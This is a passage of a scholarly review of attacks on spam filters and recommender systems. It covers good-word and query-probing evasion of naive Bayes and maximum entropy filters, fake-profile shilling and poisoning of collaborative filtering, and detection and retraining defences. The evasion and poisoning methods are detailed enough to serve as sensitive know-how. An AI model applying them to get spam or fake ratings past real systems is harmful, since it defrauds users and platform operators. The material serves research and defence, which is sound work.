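Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, had much more success with random words. They added between 10 and 400 words to a very short advertisement for anti-spyware software, making 1,000 versions at each length. The words came from a dictionary in one series and from a list of common English words, without those typical of spam, in the other. They tested the messages on two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, which they had trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections.

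CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes can label a message "unsure" as well as "spam" or "ham". With 100 common words added, it accepted 943 of the 1,000 messages as ham and labeled the other 57 unsure. It took about four times as many dictionary words to get a similar result. Adding 100 of them got no message accepted as ham, but adding 400 got 858 accepted. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement cut the number accepted with 100 common words from 943 to 735, but with 200 common words it still accepted every message.

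With 50 common words added, SpamBayes classified none of the messages as ham and 984 as unsure. Graham-Cumming later overstated this result when he wrote that 50 common words were enough to get past the filter.

People on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list doubted that the test was realistic. Pitt (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, pointed out that the advertisement had lost nearly all its headers, including the record of the servers it had passed through. Every real message carries that record, and a filter can use it as evidence. Pitt also suspected that 3,000 messages from a public collection would contain many more common words than one person's mail, so the filter would treat those words as stronger signs of ham than it should. Meyer (2004), in the same discussion, objected to taking the spam and the ham from different collections. A filter trained that way can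 learn to tell the collections apart instead of recognizing spam.

Meyer then repeated the experiment, once with public mail and once with a filter trained on Meyer's own mail. The table gives the number of messages out of 1,000 that SpamBayes classified as ham, followed by the number it classified as unsure.

| Common words added | Wittel and Wu, public mail | Meyer, public mail | Meyer, own mail |
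|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 ham, 984 unsure | 319 ham, 674 unsure | 0 ham, 343 unsure |
| 100 | 943 ham, 57 unsure | 781 ham, 219 unsure | 0 ham, 495 unsure |
| 200 | 1,000 ham, 0 unsure | 986 ham, 14 unsure | 0 ham, 613 unsure |
| 300 | 1,000 ham, 0 unsure | 997 ham, 3 unsure | 0 ham, 903 unsure |

The personal filter classified no message as ham, at any length. Meyer used the same stripped-down advertisement in both tests, so the missing headers cannot account for the difference. It came from the training mail, as Graham's argument would predict. The attack still created work, because somebody has to look through the "unsure" messages. Training on a more selective set of messages limited these to at most 294 in 1,000. Meyer's test covered only one person's mail, so it is weak evidence for personal filters in general.

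### Spam filtering as a game

Developers usually responded to a new trick only after it had appeared. Dalvi and colleagues wanted a filter that could predict the spammer's next move. They described spam filtering as a game between two players, each with its own gains and costs.

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Finding one here is impractical because a strategy has to specify what to do with every possible message, and the number of such strategies is astronomical. Dalvi and colleagues therefore studied a short sequence of moves. They started with an ordinary naive Bayes filter trained on unaltered mail, worked out the spammer's best response to it, and then worked out the filter's best response to the spammer.

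The spammer's move is an optimisation problem. For every possible change to a message, the spammer knows the cost and how far the change would lower the naive Bayes score (the sum of word weights). The task is to

minimise the total cost of the chosen changes

subject to: total drop in score ≥ original score − threshold, with at most one change to each feature.

The spam score of the invented pills advertisement had to fall by 6, and the three added words lowered it by 3, 2 and 2. No two of them were enough, so the disguise needed all three. At a cost of 1 per word, the minimum is therefore 3.

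When adding any word carries the same penalty, the spammer can add the words that lower the spam score most, one after another, until the message passes. When the penalties differ, the problem becomes as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case. Dalvi and colleagues got around this by rounding the scores to whole numbers. A program can then consider one feature at a time and build a table of the changes that lower the score by 1, 2 and so on with the smallest total penalty. In their slowest scenario, this took about half a second per message.

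The filter's reply is to ask where a message might have come from. An ordinary filter estimates how often spammers write a message like the one it has received. The adversary-aware filter also considers every other message that a spammer could have turned into this one:

P(seeing message x′ given spam) = the sum of P(x given spam), over all messages x that the spammer would have sent as x′

The disguised pills advertisement scored 2. The old filter would have blocked it if it had not contained "meeting", "attached" and "agenda", and adding those three words is the easiest way to disguise it. The aware filter therefore adds the probability of the undisguised advertisement to its estimate that the message is spam.

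Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. The spammer could add up to about twenty words, add 200 characters' worth of words, or replace up to twenty words with synonyms. These are the results when blocking a legitimate message cost the filter ten times as much as missing a spam:

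| Spammer's method | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, with a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. The aware filter brought the number missed back to 93, undoing nearly all of the damage. Most of the messages it still missed would probably have gotten through without added words. It blocked no legitimate messages in the two word-adding tests, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two. The attack may have looked stronger than it would be elsewhere, because the legitimate mail came from a linguistics mailing list, which is full of technical terms that rarely appear in spam.

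These results assume that the spammer and the filter have complete knowledge of each other, except that the spammer doesn't know the filter has changed. The spammer knows every weight in the original filter and always chooses the disguise that takes the least effort, and the filter knows how much effort each change takes. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that such complete knowledge was unlikely in practice, though they thought each side could make a rough guess about the other.

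The formula depends heavily on the spammer playing as expected. If a spammer added a few more good words than necessary, the message would no longer carry the disguise that takes the least effort, and the aware filter could fail to trace it back to its original. A spammer who used no disguise might do even better. The method assumes that any spammer who could easily disguise a blatant advertisement would do so. It therefore sets the probability that a spammer would send the undisguised version to zero and, taken literally, would deliver it. A usable filter would have to allow for spammers who make mistakes or do not bother, which Dalvi and colleagues listed among the problems for future work.

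They also ran the game for many rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the filter's latest decisions and added the best words according to that model. The aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its average gain kept alternating between two values instead of settling.

The good words caused this. If "syntax" is a strong sign of legitimate mail, the spammer adds it to every message. The next model learns from that spam, and the word stops being a useful sign. The spammer then switches to other words, so in the following round "syntax" appears only in legitimate mail and becomes a good word again. Each new model in the experiment learned only from the latest round. A filter that also learned from older spam would presumably take longer to count "syntax" as good again.

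### Searching for good words in a shared filter

Graham wanted everyone to have a personal filter, but he thought the few people who respond to spam would probably not bother to train one. He therefore urged AOL and Microsoft to start all their users off with a filter based on everyone's mail. A shared filter has a single list of good words, so a spammer who learns them from one account can use them against all the others.

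Lowd and Meek attacked shared filters in their 2005 paper on good word attacks. They had 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail volunteers, too few per person to train personal filters, so they trained one naive Bayes filter and one maximum entropy filter for all users. Each used almost 290,000 features. They set the thresholds so that both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Some of this high rate reflects users who labelled messages wrongly or disagreed about what spam is. The filters were easier to evade at 5%, and a commercial filter that blocked far less legitimate mail would probably have been easier still.

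To compare the two filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights total −1 will then get half of the blocked spam through. If the words have an average weight of −0.01, the spammer needs 100 of them.

They first tried passive attacks. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. The most common words in news articles, conversation and online discussions helped, but it took 845 to 2,110 of them. The best passive method was to choose words that are much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam, using public collections of both. Adding 112 words chosen using 1987 Reuters news stories was enough to get half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and 149 words chosen using 1992 Usenet posts were enough for the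 maximum entropy filter.

A spammer without feedback could not have counted on those two figures, because the word collection that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other. It would have taken 735 of the Reuters words that worked so well on naive Bayes to beat maximum entropy. Even so, words from old news stories did work against a shared filter, so the spammer did not need personal words such as the names of a recipient's friends or hotels.

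In an active attack, the spammer tests words by sending messages to an account behind the filter. Most messages are useless for this because they score so far above or below the filter's threshold that adding one word wouldn't change its decision. Lowd and Meek's method therefore first finds a message that the filter only just blocks. It takes one legitimate message and one spam message, removes any words from the legitimate message that aren't in the spam, and then adds the spam's words one at a time until the filter blocks the result.

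The table applies this to the invented weights from the pills example, with the same threshold of 3. The spammer sees only the last column.

| Change | Message | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | meeting agenda attached today | −7 | delivered |
| Remove "meeting" | agenda attached today | −4 | delivered |
| Remove "agenda" | attached today | −2 | delivered |
| Remove "attached" | today | 0 | delivered |
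| Add "buy" | today buy | 2 | delivered |
| Add "cheap" | today buy cheap | 4 | blocked |

The last two messages differ by one word and lie on either side of the threshold. The spammer can now add dictionary words to "today buy cheap", one at a time. If the filter delivers the message with "meeting" in it, "meeting" must have a negative weight. Lowd and Meek called this the First-N attack, because it stops after finding the first n good words. It can fail if the two messages differ by a word with a very large weight, leaving the message too far above the threshold for any single word to bring it back. In that case the spammer starts again with a different pair of messages.

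First-N finds good words but doesn't show which are best. The Best-N attack ranks them by testing how well they offset bad words. To find bad words, the spammer adds dictionary words to the message that only just passed and notes which ones get it blocked. Suppose "offer" is one of them, with a weight of +2. Adding it to "today buy cheap" raises the score to 6. Adding "meeting" then lowers the score to 3, and the message passes, but adding "attached" instead lowers it only to 4, and the filter blocks it. The spammer learns that "meeting" is the stronger word without seeing any weights. Repeating the test with other bad words narrows the list to the best n.

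The next table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive attack | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether the extra test messages are worth sending depends on how many accounts the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million messages through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Graham-Cumming, by contrast, had to use 10,000 messages on one inbox.

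### Why the more accurate filter was easier to evade

The maximum entropy filter did better than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam when both filters blocked 10% of legitimate messages. But nine well-chosen words were enough to get half the spam it had blocked through, compared with 29 for naive Bayes.

The reason is that naive Bayes sets each word's weight separately, while maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to separate the two classes as well as possible. In this case, maximum entropy training gave a few features very large weights. Its most negative weight was −0.63, so that one feature moved the median blocked message almost two thirds of the way to getting through the filter. The most negative weight in naive Bayes was −0.13. The average negative weights were nearly the same, at about −0.023 and −0.024.

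The best passive attack needed more words against maximum entropy than against naive Bayes because a spammer who is guessing will seldom pick the few words with the largest weights. A spammer can find those words by sending test messages. The nine best words for maximum entropy must have had an average weight of about −0.11, compared with −0.034 for the 29 best in naive Bayes. A test on ordinary mail would not have revealed this weakness, since people who write honest messages do not search for the words with the most extreme weights.

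Lowd and Meek tried to make the maximum entropy filter harder to evade by training a second one with a stronger penalty on large weights. Each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many test messages. The new filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes, and they expected that reducing the weights further would make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

### Disguising one message at the lowest cost

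A list of good words works on any spam message, but smaller changes may be enough to disguise a particular one. In their other 2005 paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek asked how close a spammer could get to the smallest change that gets a message past the filter, using only test messages. The spammer needs to find just one slightly changed version that passes, without reconstructing the whole filter. Lowd and Meek counted an attack as efficient if the number of test messages grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features, such as its square or cube.

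They proved results for linear classifiers, which add up weights and compare the total with a threshold, as both Hotmail filters did. If every feature can take any numerical value, the spammer needs to change only the one with the largest weight relative to the cost of changing it. The spammer can find that feature, and get as close to the lowest cost as desired, by increasing and decreasing each feature in turn until the filter's output changes.

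Spam filters usually record only whether a word is present, so the spammer cannot increase a feature gradually. For these yes/no features, Lowd and Meek proved that a spammer can always find a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum, provided that every change costs the same. The method starts with a message that passes, such as an ordinary legitimate email, and treats it as the original spam with many changes. It then repeats two steps:

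1. Undo any change that the message does not need in order to pass.
2. Replace any two changes with a single new one, if the message still passes.

To see why this leads to at most twice the minimum number of changes, suppose the method has stopped at ten changes when four different ones would have been enough. The best of those four must provide at least a quarter of the required drop in score. No nine of the ten provide the whole drop, or the first step would have removed the tenth. The two weakest therefore together provide less than two ninths of it, which is less than a quarter. Replacing them with the best of the four would have kept the message below the threshold, so the second step would have found this swap and the method would not have stopped.

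Some facts about the filter are also hard for the spammer to learn. With yes/no features, deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of other words brings the score almost exactly to the threshold. Finding such a combination amounts to the subset sum problem, which is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total. This does little to protect the filter, because the spammer can find a disguise that needs few changes without knowing about such words. The twofold guarantee does not hold when some changes count more than others, nor does it extend to every kind of classifier. For example, if a filter passed only two of all possible messages and the spammer knew one of them, finding the other would take a lucky guess or an impossibly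 long search.

The method did better than its guarantee on the Hotmail filters. Lowd and Meek ran it 1,000 times for each filter and word list, and no disguise it found needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. With a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the median disguise took 23 changes for naive Bayes and 10 for maximum entropy. Finding a disguise took a median of 261,000 queries for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy, a huge number for one message. Using only the 1,000 most common words cut the queries to about 25,000 and 10,000, but the disguises needed a few more changes.

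These figures leave out the runs that failed at the start. In 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, the search never found a pair of messages with one on each side of the threshold, because it could change only words in the body and other features outweighed them. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually get around this by changing the subject line or starting with different messages.

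### Hiding the filter's answers, and retraining

The best attacks need feedback, so an obvious defence is to withhold it. Graham-Cumming recommended blocking web bugs and suppressing the error messages that a mail server sends when it rejects or cannot deliver a message. This protects a personal filter well but does much less for a large email service, where the spammer can open an account and see which messages reach the inbox.

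Lowd and Meek considered making the filter's answers unreliable instead, for example by adding occasional random errors. A spammer could overcome this by sending each test several times and taking the majority result. Making more errors near the threshold might even help the spammer, because inconsistent answers would show that a message was close to the threshold. Either way, the operator would be deliberately misclassifying real mail.

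They also didn't expect much from software that looks for lists of unrelated words, because a spammer could search the web for paragraphs rich in good words or use a language model to write sentences containing them. Two years earlier, Graham had thought a similar job would require AI.

Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective. They split 10,000 test messages in half and disguised the spam in the first half with words from a list of 1,000, adding one at a time until each message got past the filter or had 100 extra words. They then retrained the filters on the original 500,000 messages plus the disguised half, which they duplicated to give it more influence, and tested them on the second half.

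| Filter and attack | Fall in blocked spam before retraining | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, First-N | 62.52% | 0.02% more blocked |
| Naive Bayes, Best-N | 87.22% | 1.38% more blocked |
| Maximum entropy, First-N | 99.76% | 0.30% more blocked |
| Maximum entropy, Best-N | 99.94% | 0.15% fewer blocked |

The attack made the maximum entropy filter almost useless before retraining. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, and they performed no worse on undisguised spam.

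The test favoured the defence. Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters on the same word lists used to retrain them, whereas a real spammer would have reopened the test account and searched for new words. They also chose the number of duplicates that gave the best results on the test data. They called the whole experiment preliminary and did not report how much legitimate mail the retrained filters blocked, which Wittel and Wu had already said needed study.

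Retraining also takes time, and the new words keep working until it is done. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed ("and hope!") that operators could retrain their filters faster than spammers could find new words.

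## Fake users and ratings in recommender systems, 2001 to 2026

Retraining restored the spam filters because somebody had labelled the disguised messages as spam. Operators of recommender systems have no such labels. Their systems learn from ratings, purchases and page views, and a five-star rating from a fake customer looks the same as one from a real customer who rates generously.

### Early incidents at Amazon and eBay

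An early public case came in December 2002, when Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the American television preacher Pat Robertson, listed a sex manual for gay men under "Customers who shopped for this item also shopped for these items". Amazon's software compiled such lists automatically from what visitors viewed and bought. In principle, anyone could link two books by opening both pages often enough, without buying either book.

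Amazon removed the link and investigated. Its spokeswoman, Patty Smith, told the news site CNet that the result was "not that of hundreds of customers going to the same items". This rules out ordinary shopping, but Smith did not say who had created the link or how. Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* concluded that someone had tampered with the recommendations. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) also treats the case as manipulation, though perhaps not for profit. A prank on the algorithm is the most likely explanation, but Amazon's statement does not confirm it. According to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, a repost of the CNet report, another part of the page still linked to the manual late that day. Customers could enter suggestions there directly, so that link did not require fooling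 an algorithm.

Sellers on eBay had a financial motive to fake ratings, since several studies had found that sellers with better feedback got higher prices. Buyers and sellers on the auction site rate each other after a sale, and eBay turns the ratings into a public score. *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007) describes a search by Jennifer Brown and John Morgan of the University of California, Berkeley, for listings that seemed to exist only to produce positive ratings. Between June and December 2005 they found 6,526, posted by 526 sellers. More than three quarters led to a sale. Most of the items cost one cent, so the seller lost 29 cents on each after eBay's fees, but both sides gained a positive rating.

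One seller lost $87.64 on 304 such offers and reached a score of 598. The seller then auctioned undeveloped land, with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000, and received no positive feedback from the land sales. An eBay spokesperson told InternetNews, for *Playing the eBay Numbers Game*, that the company's terms of use prohibited manipulating feedback. eBay later changed its rules to stop people from padding their scores, but Dini and Spagnolo could still buy positive feedback in the field experiments they reported in *Buying reputation on eBay* (2009).

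The eBay sellers were manipulating a simple formula, as link farms did with PageRank. Other frauds of the period did not need an algorithm. ABC News' *Movie Notes* (2001) reported that Sony Pictures admitted in June 2001 that it had invented a film critic, David Manning of *The Ridgefield Press*, to praise its films in advertisements. The newspaper was a real Connecticut weekly but had no film critic. In 2004, the Canadian book-trade magazine Quill & Quire (2004) reported, Amazon accidentally revealed that a number of authors had posted glowing reviews of their own or their friends' books. These reviews mainly deceived the people who read them, though their star ratings may also have affected Amazon's rankings.

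### How two fake users change a recommendation

Manipulating a collaborative filter takes more planning, because a fake user influences only people who seem to share that user's tastes. Paul Resnick and colleagues introduced the classic user-based method in 1994. To predict what Alice will think of a book, the program first compares her past ratings with everyone else's. The usual measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two people's ratings rise and fall together and −1 if they move in opposite directions. The program then takes the k most similar people who have rated the book, called neighbours, and combines their opinions:

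predicted rating = Alice's average rating + (the sum, over the neighbours, of similarity × (neighbour's rating of the book − neighbour's average rating)) / (the sum of the similarities)

Subtracting each neighbour's average corrects for people who rate everything high or low.

Burke, Mobasher and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 1 in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*. The table leaves out four users from the example whose similarity to Alice is zero or negative. An author called Eve has added the two fake users to promote book 6, which she wrote.

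| User | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Book 5 | Book 6 | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ? | ? | |
| User 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| User 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| User 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Fake 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fake 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 0.97 |

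Suppose the program uses up to three neighbours. Before the attack, these are users 3, 4 and 2, whose average ratings are 0.44, 0.46 and 0.24. Alice's own average is 0.6, so the prediction for book 6 is

0.6 + (0.97 × (0.0 − 0.44) + 0.87 × (0.2 − 0.46) + 0.33 × (0.2 − 0.24)) / (0.97 + 0.87 + 0.33) = 0.29

For book 5, which only users 2 and 4 have rated, the formula gives 0.62. The program therefore recommends book 5.

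After the attack, the three closest people who have rated book 6 are the two fakes and user 3. The fakes' average ratings are 0.68 and 0.64, and the prediction becomes

0.6 + (1.00 × (1.0 − 0.68) + 0.97 × (1.0 − 0.64) + 0.97 × (0.0 − 0.44)) / (1.00 + 0.97 + 0.97) = 0.68

The prediction for book 5 is still 0.62, so the system now recommends Eve's book to Alice. The fake users added two high ratings and also pushed users 4 and 2, who disliked the book, out of the calculation.

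### What the attacker must know

Eve had an unrealistic advantage because one of her fake users copied Alice's ratings exactly and the other copied user 3's. O'Mahony and three colleagues made much the same assumption in the first robustness analysis of collaborative filtering, published in 2004 after early results in 2002. They studied how false ratings affect the accuracy and stability of a system's predictions. Their fake users were copies of real profiles with one rating added. Adding a high rating was a push attack, meant to make the system recommend an item more often, and adding a low rating was a nuke attack, meant to make it recommend the item less often. Researchers call the technique of adding fake profiles profile injection, or shilling.

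Few attackers can read a company's database. In a follow-up paper, *Recommender Systems*, O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005) found that attacks could succeed with little knowledge of the ratings. The table lists four kinds of push attack that researchers have studied since.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | How the fake users rate other items |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The average and spread of all ratings on the site | At random around the overall average |
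| Average | The average rating of each item | Close to each item's own average |
| Bandwagon | Which items are popular with everybody | Top marks for bestsellers, random ratings for the rest |
| Segment | Which items a particular group likes | Top marks for the group's favourites, usually the lowest mark for the rest |

The average attack needs the average ratings of many products, but many sites print these next to each product. The bandwagon attack needs no data from the site. It relies on public knowledge of which products are popular, much as spammers took good words from old news stories. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues give an example in which Eve's fake users all praise *The Da Vinci Code*, because so many real customers will have rated it too. They had found earlier that the bandwagon attack worked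 about as well as the average attack on the user-based method.

### Lam and Riedl's experiment

In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), Lam and Riedl tested random and average attacks on ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their research group at the University of Minnesota. The data contained 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users, on a scale from 1 to 5. They chose 22 target films, which had between zero and 2,654 ratings, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users who gave every target a 5 in push attacks or a 1 in nuke attacks.

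They compared the user-based method, with 20 neighbours, to an item-based one. The item-based method looks for films with similar patterns of ratings and then predicts from Alice's own ratings of those films:

predicted rating = (the sum, over similar films, of similarity × Alice's rating) / (the sum of the similarities)

Fake users can change which films count as similar, but not Alice's ratings. The prediction is a weighted average of those ratings, so it can never be higher than the highest one.

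Lam and Riedl argued that changes in predicted ratings matter less than changes in the lists people see. Raising a film's predicted rating from 2 to 3 stars achieves little if the site shows only films above 4. The median MovieLens user stopped browsing recommendations within the first 40 films, so Lam and Riedl counted how many target films appeared in each user's top 40. The table shows the push attacks with 100 fake users.

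| Method | Attack | Change in the targets' predicted ratings | Change in their top-40 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | +0.83 | +1,649% |
| User-based | Average | +1.30 | +1,918% |
| Item-based | Random | +0.07 | +229% |
| Item-based | Average | +0.47 | +117% |

The average attack on the user-based method raised the mean number of target films in a top-40 list from 0.57 to about 11, which Lam and Riedl call a nineteen-fold increase. The item-based lists started with a mean of 0.24 target films, and even the strongest push attack left them with less than one. Lam and Riedl therefore recommended the item-based method, which in many uses was at least as accurate.

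A random attack meant to suppress the targets instead raised their appearances in the item-based lists by 333%, and Lam and Riedl were not sure why. The average attack did suppress them, by 71% in the item-based lists and 75% in the user-based ones.

An operator who checked only overall accuracy could easily have missed these attacks. The mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, rose by at most 0.023 in any of the 24 experiments. Lam and Riedl pointed out, however, that researchers sometimes treat differences of that size as significant when they compare algorithms. A sudden rise might therefore alert a careful operator to some attacks, though it would not reveal which films the attacker was promoting.

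The fake users would have been easy to find by counting ratings. Each one rated every film in the system, while the average real user had rated 134. The 100 fakes made up 1.3% of the accounts after the attack but supplied about a quarter of the ratings. Lam and Riedl gave them so many because the software reduced the weight of neighbours who had few films in common with a user. They acknowledged that checking for accounts with too many ratings would expose the attack, and they expected real attackers to be more subtle.

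In the user-based system, the fewer ratings a film had, the more an attack increased its top-40 appearances. This is a problem for shops, because sellers gain most from promoting new products, which start with no ratings. Lam and Riedl suggested that operators collect the first ratings from critics or trusted volunteers. One long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were already promoting new films this way, but Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of it on the site and found none.

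### The segment attack on item-based systems

Burke, Mobasher and their colleagues thought the item-based method had done well partly because the attacks suited the user-based one. To fool the item-based method, an attacker has to make the target look similar to films the victims already like. The segment attack does this for a group of people with the same tastes. In Mobasher and colleagues' example, a children's fantasy author would rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books.

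To measure how similar two films are, the item-based method they tested takes each user who has rated both and multiplies the amounts by which the two ratings differ from that user's average. It then adds up the products and scales the sum to between −1 and 1. A real fan whose average rating is 3.6 and who gives the films a 4 and a 5 adds 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 to the sum. A fake user who gives 5 to a handful of films and 1 to nearly 1,700 others has an average barely above 1, and so adds almost 4 × 4 = 16 for any two of the films rated 5. Before scaling, that fake counts as much as about 28 such fans, which helps explain why the attack worked best when the fakes gave the lowest mark to everything else.

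Mobasher and colleagues tested this on a smaller MovieLens collection of 100,000 ratings by 943 users. They defined horror fans as users who had rated at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds* 4 or 5. The fake users gave the highest rating to such films and to the film they were promoting. With about nine fake accounts, equal to 1% of the users, the system recommended the promoted film to horror fans far more often than to users in general. The effect on fans was larger than that of any attack the group had previously examined against an item-based system.

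The attack weakened when Mobasher and colleagues defined the group more loosely, but it still strongly affected people who liked only two of the five films. A second test with fans of Harrison Ford's films gave similar results. These tests somewhat favoured the attacker, because the researchers measured success among people they had selected for liking the films that the fake users praised. A seller would have to guess which films define a group, although that is not hard for horror or children's fantasy.

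### Finding the fake profiles

The simplest detection methods look at how accounts behave. An *Economist* article, preserved on a blog as *the economist on collaborative filtering* (2005), gives the example of dozens of accounts that all appear on the same day and praise both a bestseller and a new book. A researcher named Miller had designed a system to correct scores for such dishonesty before using them, and to reward honest users with discounts or store credit. It was not ready for commercial use, partly because it made assumptions about people's ratings that might not hold in practice.

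Other methods look at the ratings themselves. Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir (2005), in *Preventing Shilling Attacks in Online Recommender Systems*, scored each user by the average, over everything the user had rated, of

|user's rating − item's average rating| / number of ratings the item has

Giving a 5 to a film with ten ratings that average 2 adds 3/10 to the score before averaging, but only 3/1,000 if the film has a thousand ratings with the same average. Accounts therefore score high when they disagree with everyone else about obscure items, which is where a push attack works best. An attacker can lower the score by also rating many popular films close to their averages, as the average attack already does.

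Mehta, Hofmann and Fankhauser (2007), in *Lies and Propaganda*, looked for groups of accounts instead. Fake users generated by the same method resemble one another more than real users do, so statistical software can detect them without labelled examples of past attacks. An attacker can make detection harder by varying the method, but random variation also makes the fake users less similar to the real users they are meant to influence.

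Finding suspicious accounts is more useful than finding a suspicious product. Burke and colleagues point out that an operator can delete accounts whose activity shows they are fake, but may be unable to separate fake ratings from real ones if the only evidence is that the overall results look biased. Sites can also slow attackers by limiting how quickly a new account can add ratings.

### Algorithms that limit manipulation

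Yan and Van Roy tried to limit the damage without identifying any fake users. They studied what they called linear algorithms, whose predictions are a weighted mixture of two sets of probabilities: those the algorithm would have learned from the honest profiles alone, and those it would have learned from the fake profiles alone. For these algorithms they proved that

distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

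Here r is the share of the data that comes from manipulators, and n is the number of products a user has rated so far. Distortion measures how far the fake data shift the predicted probabilities, averaged over those n products.

The main idea of the proof can be seen in a case where a tenth of the profiles are fake. The probability that the algorithm gives to any series of ratings by Alice is then 0.9 times the probability based on the honest profiles plus 0.1 times the probability based on the fake ones. Whatever the fake profiles contain, this is at least 0.9 times the honest probability. The fakes therefore lower the log probability of the whole series by at most ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, which averages to at most 0.105/n over n ratings. As Alice rates more products, her ratings provide more evidence that the honest profiles describe her better, and the fakes lose their influence.

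If the system predicts only whether a person will like something, its accuracy falls by at most the square root of half the distortion. With r = 0.1 and n = 21, the distortion is at most 0.005, so accuracy falls by at most about 5 percentage points. A system that was right 80% of the time would be right at least about 75% of the time, provided it made predictions for new users only after they had rated 21 products. If half the data were fake, the same guarantee would require about 139 ratings per user, slightly more than the average MovieLens user had given in Lam and Riedl's data.

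The bound does not generally hold for methods that choose nearest neighbours. When Alice adds more ratings, such a method may drop honest neighbours and keep fake ones, even if the fakes have led to bad predictions. Yan and Van Roy confirmed the difference by adding manipulated ratings to public Netflix data. The nearest-neighbour method's distortion far exceeded the bound, while that of two alternatives, including a version of naive Bayes, stayed below it.

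This guarantee covers the average over many products, and Yan and Van Roy say that it does not protect any single one. That is a serious gap, because a seller usually wants to promote one product. The bound also depends on r, which the attacker can raise by opening more accounts. Another approach, which Yan and Van Roy describe as complementary, gives new users little influence until their ratings have proved accurate. Each fake account then takes more work, but the system also learns more slowly from honest newcomers.

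### Attacks on newer recommenders

Many large sites now rely less on star ratings and more on clicks, views and purchases, and use deep networks to learn from them. The basic attack still works in principle, because the training data come from the public. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen et al., 2024) reviews more than 30 poisoning attacks and more than 40 countermeasures. It distinguishes hand-designed attacks, such as the bandwagon attack, from newer ones that use machine learning to create the fake users.

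Some of these newer attacks train two neural networks against each other. One generates fake profiles and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so the fakes become more realistic as training continues. Other attackers build a substitute recommender from whatever data they can collect, then search for the fake ratings that would make it recommend their product to the most people. Nguyen and colleagues warn that attacks tailored to one kind of model can do much more damage than general-purpose ones. Tailored attacks also require the attacker to know or guess what kind of model a company uses.

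In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) studied the method that may have linked Pat Robertson's book to the sex manual, in which an attacker keeps visiting two pages one after the other until the site treats them as related. They worked out how best to divide a limited number of fake visits among popular items, and showed that the attack could change recommendations on live services, including YouTube, Amazon and eBay, and not only in simulations. Fake visits require no purchases or written reviews, and on some sites they don't require an account.

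### Laboratory attacks and observed fraud

Researchers have mostly tested these attacks by adding invented users to real data. In *An Empirical Analysis of Collaborative Recommender Systems Robustness to Shilling Attacks*, Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera instead used existing reviews that were probably fraudulent. They trained five recommendation methods on four Yelp and Amazon datasets, with and without the suspected spammers, and compared the results.

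On average, the predicted ratings of the attacked products changed by only 0.087 to 0.160 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 points in earlier simulations. These figures may overstate the spammers' success, because they count changes in either direction. The spammers also did not get noticeably more of their products into people's top five recommendations, even in the Yelp restaurant data, where suspected spammers made up 20% of the users.

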